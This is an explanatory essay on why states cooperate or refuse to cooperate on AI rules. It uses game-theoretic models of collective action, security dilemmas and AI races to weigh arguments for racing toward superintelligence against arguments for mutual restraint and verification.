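# Why States Cooperate or Refuse to Cooperate on AI Rules: Collective Action and Race Dynamics

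## What states are asked to agree on, and why agreement is hard

Governments are trying to agree on common rules for how states and companies develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 they have met at a series of summits, in the United Nations, in talks on military AI and in direct contacts between the United States and China, partly because some of the risks cross borders. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a panel of 40 experts warns that advanced systems may let novices do serious harm in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human interests and people can no longer correct it, could hurt countries that had no part in building the system.

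The states that lead in AI often refuse to endorse joint texts, even those with no legal force, and their refusals follow no obvious pattern. In early February 2026, the United States and China both opted out of a non-binding text on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). Two weeks later, both endorsed a general declaration on AI in New Delhi (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Neither opposition to all cooperation nor a willingness to sign any non-binding text would explain both decisions.

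### What the rules would require

Proposals for AI rules range from record-keeping to prohibition. The A Coruña text, which came out of the REAIM summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is among the milder ones. It invites states to test military AI systems against requirements proportionate to the risks, review AI-enabled weapons for compliance with international law, keep audit trails and incident-reporting procedures, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It says that AI systems that advise commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and lets the degree of human involvement depend on the context.

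Some of these requests are harder for a state to accept than others. Testing takes time and may expose secrets to whoever runs the tests. The United Nations panel notes that AI companies now largely design the safety evaluations of their own products, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. A common testing rule with outside examiners would therefore be a real change. Incident reports take little effort to write, but a rival can read them as a list of weaknesses. Human control of weapons slows their use, which matters most to a state whose adversary lets its weapons operate without such control. An expert commission attached to the REAIM summits made a much firmer demand for human control, recommending a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The A Coruña drafters left it out. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future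 of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, attributes the omission to the reluctance of nuclear-armed states to accept any conditions on their arsenals.

The most far-reaching proposals would limit development itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study with two authors from the institute, defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. A state that accepts a prohibition forgoes such a system for as long as the ban lasts, whereas a testing rule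 would only delay it somewhat. If a rival cheats on the ban, the loss may be permanent.

### Declarations, resolutions and treaties

Texts differ in how firmly they bind states as well as in how much they demand. A declaration is a statement that governments endorse, usually at the end of a summit. It creates no legal duty, and diplomats choose its verbs to reflect that. At the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, governments "take note of" a charter on access to AI that they describe as voluntary and non-binding, and most of the other commitments are worded similarly. A state gives up very little by signing such a text, so its signature is weak evidence that it would accept restraint.

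Governments evidently expect endorsing a declaration to have consequences, which helps explain why some refuse. Endorsement gives allies and domestic critics a standard to cite against a government. RSIS treats endorsement as an indicator of how far states support limits on military AI. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the A Coruña process, told reporters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text, Dawn reported.

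A resolution of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can direct the UN's own bodies but generally only recommends conduct to states. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), one resolution in 2025 created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 with all 193 member states taking part. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the dialogue has only one more session under its current one. The UN Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every member, but the United States and China can each veto any that would bind them.

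A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, legally binds only the states that ratify it. Even those states may not comply, because no higher authority can make them keep their word. A treaty works to the extent that its members can detect cheating and respond to it. A binding agreement may also demand little of its members. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, but a state can join an organisation without accepting any limit on its own AI.

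### Public goods and free riding

Even if every government wanted to reduce the dangers of AI, they might still fail to act because they face a collective action problem. All would gain from joint restraint or effort, but each would gain more by leaving it to the others.

The classic account, economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), deals with public goods, which are benefits that reach everyone, whether or not they contributed. Published knowledge of how to control powerful AI systems would be a public good, and so would the absence of a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues describe uncontrolled superintelligence as a "public cost" because it would threaten both the state that built it and that state's rivals.

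Agreement is hard because each state can gain by leaving safety research to others. In a simple example, ten states can each spend 1 unit on research, and every unit spent yields 3 units of benefit, shared equally among the ten. A state gets back only 0.3 units of benefit for the unit it spends. If all ten contribute, each comes out 2 ahead, but if only nine do, the tenth gains 2.7 without spending anything. This is free riding, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint or effort without contributing. Every state has the same incentive, and if all ten act on it, no research is funded and no state benefits.

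*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper that applies game theory to AI governance and other cases, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the insight that the temptation to defect grows with the size of the group when each member bears only a small fraction of the harm it causes. In the example above, shrinking the group to two removes that temptation. If only two states share the 3 units, each receives 1.5 for every 1 it spends, so it gains by paying whatever the other does. A large state in a group of ten also gains by paying if it receives more than 1 of the 3 units, and it will pay alone while the other nine ride free.

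Free riding is a plausible explanation for why many smaller states might contribute little to shared testing or safety research. It fits the United States and China less well, because there are only two of them and each would bear much of the harm from any disaster it helped to cause. Each also worries that the other will get ahead, a concern that is absent from the public goods example.

### The security dilemma

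In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind, so all of them may end up less secure than when they started. John Herz coined the term in 1950, and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave it its best-known analysis in 1978.

In AI, one state might train a model to find flaws in its own computer networks before an enemy does. The same model can find flaws in other states' networks. A rival can see this capability but not the first state's intentions, so it speeds up its own programme and perhaps cuts back on testing. The first state takes the rival's haste as proof that the threat was real, even though neither planned an attack. In Dasdan's summary, Jervis held that this dynamic can persist even when every state prefers peace, because states with no authority above them find it hard to make credible promises.

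At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that Russia and China were moving very fast, which created urgency both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. He called governments' position a "prisoner's dilemma", Dawn reported. Politicians and commentators often use that phrase for any failure of rivals to cooperate. Jervis analysed the security dilemma more carefully, as two different games with quite different prospects for agreement.

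### Two games

Two states, A and B, can each cooperate, for example by testing their AI systems thoroughly before using them, or press ahead without cooperating. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better. A state's best reply to a known choice by the other depends only on how its payoffs rank, but their sizes also matter when it has to weigh probabilities or later rounds.

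The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A does not cooperate** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by pressing ahead. If B presses ahead, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by pressing ahead. A does better by pressing ahead in either case, and the same is true of B. So both press ahead and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

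Game theorists look for stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, which Roussel and colleagues define as combinations of choices from which no player can benefit by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, the outcome in which neither player cooperates. Talking does not help, at least in a single round, because even if A were certain that B would cooperate, A would still prefer the 5 it gets by defecting to the 3 it gets by cooperating.

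The second table shows a trust game, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does too.

| Trust game | B cooperates | B does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A does not cooperate** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here, if B cooperates, A gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by pressing ahead. If B presses ahead, A gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by pressing ahead. A's best choice is to do whatever B does. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both states cooperate and one where neither does. Both prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second because a state that starts cooperating alone drops from 2 to 0.

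A's best choice now depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to B cooperating. Cooperating gives A an average payoff of 4*p*, while pressing ahead gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better for A when *p* exceeds two thirds, so A needs to be fairly confident that B will cooperate, though well short of certain. Anything that raises A's confidence past this threshold can change its behaviour, and inspections or a record of kept promises might do so.

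The two games differ only in whether a state gains by exploiting a partner that cooperates. For AI, that depends largely on how the winner's advantage compares with the harm from losing control. The winner's advantage is how much better off the first state to reach a decisive AI capability is than the second. Researchers disagree about the size of both. Observers can't settle the dispute just by watching what states do, because mutual refusal is a stable outcome in both games. Two governments that press ahead and decline to sign agreements may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or they may be in a trust game but not trust each other.

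### When the game repeats

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is more feasible than the first table suggests, because states interact repeatedly. Suppose A and B play the game repeatedly with no fixed end, and B cooperates until A cheats, then never cooperates again. Suppose also that A values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before. If *d* is 0.8, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.8 to A today.

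If A always cooperates, it receives 3 in every round, worth in total

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*).

If A cheats now, it receives 5 once and then 1 in every later round, worth

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

Cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating when 3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, which means *d* ≥ ½. At *d* = ½, both are worth 6. A state that values the next round at more than half of the present one does strictly better by cooperating. At *d* = 0.8, for instance, steady cooperation is worth 15 to A and cheating is worth 9.

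Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If B never cooperates, A's best reply is never to cooperate either, so permanent refusal is also stable. With *d* at 0.8, each state gets 15 if both cooperate and 5 if both refuse from the start. A state that cheats gets 9, and one that offers cooperation to a partner who always refuses gets 4. These totals have the same ranking as the payoffs in the trust game, so over many rounds a prisoner's dilemma between patient states becomes a problem of trust.

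The result depends on conditions that AI may not meet, including prompt detection. If B notices the cheating one round late, A collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. The feasibility of any deal therefore depends heavily on verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement.

Cooperation also depends on the game continuing. The fraction *d* reflects both a government's patience and the chance of a next round in which punishment can still hurt. If a government values next year at 0.9 of this one but sees an even chance that somebody will win the contest outright before then, its effective *d* is 0.45 and it gains more by cheating. A belief in a large and imminent winner's advantage can therefore undo cooperation between otherwise patient governments. General theorems, which Dasdan credits to Drew Fudenberg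 and Eric Maskin, show that repeated play can sustain cooperation when players are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating well enough. Dasdan leaves open whether AI development meets those requirements.

### Who is in the competition

For the most advanced AI, tables with two players are defensible, even though they drastically simplify a world with 193 UN members. According to the United Nations panel, the United States in 2025 had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, the supercomputers on which developers train and run advanced models. China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%.

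The United Nations panel took these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses public records up to March 2025 and covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The dataset records where the machines are rather than who uses them, and a company in one country can rent computing power in another. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures ownership and finds a wider gap. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. China looks much closer when measured by output. The panel cites a count of 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world.

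Whichever measure one prefers, an agreement to limit the most advanced AI would achieve little without both countries. The figures are also a reason for caution about the payoff tables, which give A and B identical positions when real states may be ahead or behind. A state with a long lead may be able to pause safely, even if a state close behind would see the pause as its chance to catch up, or it may see no reason to give up a contest it is winning. Other governments also have some influence over how fast anyone can build, because firms based in their countries dominate particular steps in the supply chain for AI chips. These firms include the Dutch maker of lithography machines ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

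There are three competing explanations for what states have signed and refused to sign since 2023. The first is that they are trapped in a race, in which each speeds up AI development or cuts precautions for fear that a rival will get ahead, and restraint would leave any leading state worse off whatever the others do. The second is that restraint would serve each leading state's interest, but agreement fails because neither side trusts the other to keep its commitments. The third is that the leading states are fighting over whose rules prevail, so each backs the texts and institutions that extend its own influence and stays out of those that extend its rival's.

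## The view that states cannot afford to slow down

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously believe that the leading states are trapped in a race and argue that their own country has to win it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Officials in Washington make shorter versions of the argument. In June 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Banks called the competition a moral race as well as an economic one.

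The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the superintelligence that might follow it. AGI means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy and the military.

### The case for racing

The argument starts with how large the winner's advantage could be. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to put billions of automated scientists and engineers to work and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's in the Gulf War of 1991. With technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, the coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, while tens of thousands of Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. It could even defeat nuclear deterrence, because the leader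 could find and disable an enemy's submarines and missile launchers before they fired. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

The next premise is that the rival will not stop. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese laboratories were well behind, but he expected China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what was at stake. He argued that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, that its factories could already make usable AI chips, and that poor security at American laboratories would let Chinese spies steal their algorithms. Dasdan points out that the same models serve civilian and military purposes, so economic competition would keep development going even if two countries' armed forces agreed to stop.

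Proponents of this view also argue that a treaty would not hold such a rival back, because cheating would be detected too late or not at all. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". His main worry is "breakout", in which a state abandons the agreement, races through the intelligence explosion and wins before anyone can respond. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, answered the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence with a piece titled *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025). Another AEI article, *Stop the AI Pause*, notes that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them.

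If this is right, a state that slows down alone gives the lead to a less careful rival and removes none of the danger. In September 2026, two members of Congress announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place (ITIF, 2026).

Aschenbrenner's version of the argument is stronger than most because he also claims that moving fast now would let a country be more careful later. He accepts that nobody yet knows how to control superhuman systems reliably, and that developers may have to stop for perhaps six months at a critical point. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could use part of it for such a pause, whereas a country two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety".

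### A race in which precautions cost speed

Before the current rivalry began, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave a mathematical version of the idea that a close race makes everyone careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016.

Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

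A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, reflects how much skill counts compared with risk-taking, since cutting corners can make up for only a small part of a large gap in capability.

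Take first the case in which no team knows any capability, not even its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and letting a rival win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the team gains *εes*/*μ*. Against that, it makes its own AI riskier by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the two amounts are equal:

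*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. With two teams and enmity of one half, both choose complete safety, because coming second is no longer bad enough to justify the risk.

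If each team learns only its own capability, a strong team can take precautions and still have a good chance of winning, but a weak team has little chance unless it skips them. Disasters therefore happen mainly when every team is weak.

When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Suppose the leader is ahead by *g* and has safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety below *s* − *g*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *g* to that team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team prefers to lose as long as *s* is no more than *g*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at *g*/*e*, or at 1 if *g* is larger than *e*.

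The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is higher when teams know more, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, however, the risk falls from 56% when teams know only their own capability to 42% when they know everything. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak winner becomes less likely.

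The model supports one of Aschenbrenner's points, that a large, visible lead lets the leader be careful. But it also implies that the way people usually argue for racing makes a race more dangerous, because persuading a government that defeat would be as bad as catastrophe raises *e*. The model gives the teams no way to make an agreement, so it can show how dangerous a race would be but not that states are bound to have one.

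### Adding luck

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, and a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*)),

where e is the mathematical constant and *m* is what they call decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and 95% at *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the outcome approaches the certain win of the older model.

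Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because states gain little by sacrificing safety for a slightly better score when luck will probably settle the race. The change also qualifies the result on information. When capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut their precautions drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6.

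The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up, but did not build enough missiles to match their claims. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built as fast as it could. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper's cases were chosen to illustrate its model, so they do not test it, but this one shows a state racing hard while wrongly believing that its rival was ahead.

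Nobody has measured *m* for AI. People who think computing power largely determines who wins implicitly assume a high value. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, takes that position in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* and predicts that the country with the best models and infrastructure will probably win the 21st century. Such a race, between bitter rivals who know they are close, is about the most dangerous possible in either model.

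### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Neither model covers whether a state would do better to stay out of the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models that choice. Two identical countries each pick a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives *A* and the other receives *B*, so the winner's advantage is *A* − *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war.

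Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and costs it *c*. Racing is therefore the better reply if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival instead accelerates, a country bears *c* whatever it does, so accelerating too improves its chances without adding to its losses. Racing is therefore always the best reply to racing. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the inequality holds and in a trust game when *c* is larger.

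If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain from racing against a restrained rival is 20. The table shows a country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 20 and when it is above 20.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep to the baseline** | 60 | 60 |
| **It accelerates alone** | 70 | 50 |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 | 30 |
| **It holds back alone** | 30 | 10 |

This result depends heavily on the assumption that one racing country causes all of the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among those that future work might change. If a second racer made disaster more likely, holding back could be the best choice even against a rival that races. With the numbers above, this would be the case if the second racer added more than 20 to the shared cost.

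Time matters too. In another version the countries choose a pace and keep it until AGI arrives, which fails to happen in any given round with probability *p*. Meanwhile they earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Mutual restraint is stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is what a country earns per round when both hold back and *F* is what it would earn by accelerating alone. At *c* = 10 and *p* = 0.9, restraint has to pay only about 1.1 more per round than racing. At *p* = 0.5 it has to pay 10 more. A government that thinks AGI is close will therefore find restraint much harder to justify than one that thinks it is far off, even if they agree about everything else.

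Dasdan's working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* takes a more general approach, listing five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy. First, there are several independent actors. Second, each chooses between restraint and advance, and advancing harms the others. Third, each does better by advancing, whatever the others do. Fourth, all would still be better off if all held back. Fifth, obstacles such as the lack of a world authority or of reliable monitoring hinder enforcement.

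His main theorem, whose proof has been checked by computer at his request, relies on only two of the conditions. If each actor always does better by advancing, but all would be better off if everyone held back, then the only stable outcome of a single round is the bad one in which everyone advances. The converse also holds when the actors are identical. Weak enforcement affects only whether the bad outcome persists when the game repeats. Earlier versions of the paper included persistence in the theorem, but the November 2026 version treats it as a hypothesis.

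Dasdan argues that AI development plausibly meets the conditions, but says he has not established this in general. One difficulty is that a state confident of winning may prefer the race to mutual restraint, in which case there is a conflict of interest and no shared loss to avoid. He answers that a disaster would hit the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that rivals may soon copy or steal whatever the winner has. But if a lead is that easy to lose, winning brings less advantage, and states have less reason to race.

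### How decisive would winning be?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant most of what advocates of racing believe but question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. Very advanced AI might well give a country power over rivals that have only today's systems, but it would not follow that the country could dominate a rival one step behind. If capability came in numbered levels, domination might require level 30 against level 15. A gap that large is hard to open because catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, spies can steal models, and a country that sees itself losing can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

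Defenders can answer that better security would protect a lead and that an intelligence explosion would widen it quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their doubts are not conclusive. But they note that the winner can dominate only if it keeps control of its AI, and that it would be most likely to lose control during a rapid, incautious explosion.

They also argue that racing raises the risk of war. If governments believe that the first AGI will bring domination, each has a reason to attack before the other finishes. AI that could locate submarines and mobile launchers would make a disarming first strike look feasible, and a government that merely suspected an enemy of having such a system could put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert. Faster military decisions would leave less time to correct mistakes. Aschenbrenner treats the ability to defeat a nuclear deterrent as a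 reason to get there first, but his opponents can take the same forecast as a reason to expect a nuclear-armed rival to act before that happens.

### Will the rival race anyway?

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think that a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. Since then, American companies have spent far more than Chinese ones. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *China, the United States, and the AI Race* suggests that China may be racing on "an entirely different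 course".

These facts count against the view that the two countries are in a close race, but they are weaker evidence about intentions. Brookings attributes China's position partly to American export controls on chips and to limited capital, and a country that spends less because it has less money might still refuse to stop. Aschenbrenner's forecast was about what China would do after its leaders came to believe in AGI. Evidence from before that point cannot refute the forecast, but it also gives other governments little reason to be certain of it.

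American policy has not gone as Aschenbrenner predicted either. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's predictions, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. A government convinced that the next few years would decide its survival would probably not loosen controls on the chips its rival needs.

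The more serious objection is that racing creates a security dilemma. A country that announces a race gives its opponent a reason to join, and may convince it that mutual restraint is impossible. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### Would cheating go unseen?

The Soviet programme that AEI cites is a real precedent, but only for treaties like the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. AI developers can copy software instantly and hide some of their work, Dasdan notes, but the largest training runs need specialised chips and data centres, which outsiders can partly observe.

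Detection does not have to be certain, either. Dasdan works out when a threat to stop cooperating for good will deter cheating that the other side notices only with probability *ψ* in each round. Let *G* be the one-off gain from cheating, *v* the benefit per round of mutual cooperation over mutual refusal, and *d*, as before, the weight a state gives to the next round. With no false alarms, the threat works if

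*G*/*v* ≤ *ψd*/(1 − *d*).

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the one-round gain from cheating (*G*) and the per-round value of continued cooperation (*v*) are both 2. If *d*, the weight a state gives the next round relative to the current one, is 0.8, a one-in-four chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If *d* is 0.5, the other side has to catch every violation. Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout is therefore stronger than the claim that cheating would be invisible. The prospect of an early win lowers *d*, and below 0.5 even perfect detection would not deter cheating.

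Some advocates of competition are still open to an agreement. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, told a House committee that the United States would out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the race to superintelligence could not be won, "only survived". Beall (2025) favoured a narrow dialogue with China and thought an agreement might be possible with adequate verification.

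### Does a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lead long enough to allow for a delay. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the Washington Examiner that the usual estimate had been that China was about seven months behind, and described how Chinese companies narrow the gap by training on the output of American models. Seven months would barely cover the six-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it.

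Even a long lead may not reduce the risk of a race between bitter rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) models a leader and a laggard that can each deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the model shows that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. When enmity is high, the leader may be careful, but the laggard has a strong incentive not to be. Anyone who advocates a commanding American lead therefore has to explain why China would stay cautious after falling behind.

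### The reply open to defenders of the race

The best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum comes from their own payoffs. They revise a prisoner's dilemma to reflect the dangers of racing and their doubts about domination. In the revised version, a state gets 3 if both refrain, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it refrains alone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, and it is true that racing is no longer strictly dominant. But racing is still never worse than refraining, and it is better whenever the rival races. If a state's choice had no effect on its rival's, any doubt that the rival would refrain would be enough to favour racing.

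Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that a state can influence the other's choice through its own restraint, through cooperation, or by threatening to sabotage a project that goes too far. The payoffs in the table show how much influence a state needs for refraining to be the better choice. If the rival refrains with probability *q* when the state refrains and with probability *r* when the state races, refraining is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 1 + 2*r*. If *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, refraining is better, by 2.4 to 2. If *r* is also 0.8, racing is better, by 2.6 to 2.4.

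## The view that restraint serves each state's own interest

A state might have reason to hold back even if it could not influence its rival, because racing could be too dangerous for the state itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue this from premises that advocates of racing already accept. They ask what would follow if superintelligence were as powerful as Leopold Aschenbrenner and others believe, without trying to show that it is close or especially hard to control.

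### How the case for racing undermines itself

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. Otherwise a state could tolerate coming second. It also assumes that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If China's leaders did not, they would have no reason to race, and the United States would have no competitor.

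Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue that a race could start a war, because a state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack first. China might use cyberattacks or strike data centres and chip factories, betting that the conflict would stay limited. There are three conditions under which China might not attack, but each weakens the case for racing. China might not grasp what was at stake, in which case it would not be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, which is unlikely given the buildings, electricity and staff involved. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. An American project would also speed up China's if Chinese spies could steal the work, and give China more reason to attack if they couldn't.

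The same assumptions also imply a higher risk of losing control of AI. A lead is decisive only if the leader's capability jumps faster than rivals can copy it or react, and methods of control that worked before such a jump might fail afterwards. Losing control would also be worse, since a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too.

Even if a state won the race and kept control of its AI system, the few people in charge of that system could overpower the rest of the government. This possibility is a problem for anyone who wants to race in order to protect democracy. An authoritarian ruling party might also worry that those people would turn on it.

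Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, but they are less sure about the risk of war. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, and leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction would see no reason to attack. They expect the danger of an attack to grow if one side's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion.

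### How much trust a state would need

If these dangers are serious, the choice between racing and holding back is a trust game, as Katzke and Futerman conclude. Their payoff table seems to contain a slip, since as printed it makes holding back the better choice even against a rival that races. Swapping the two affected entries makes the table match their text. A state then gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

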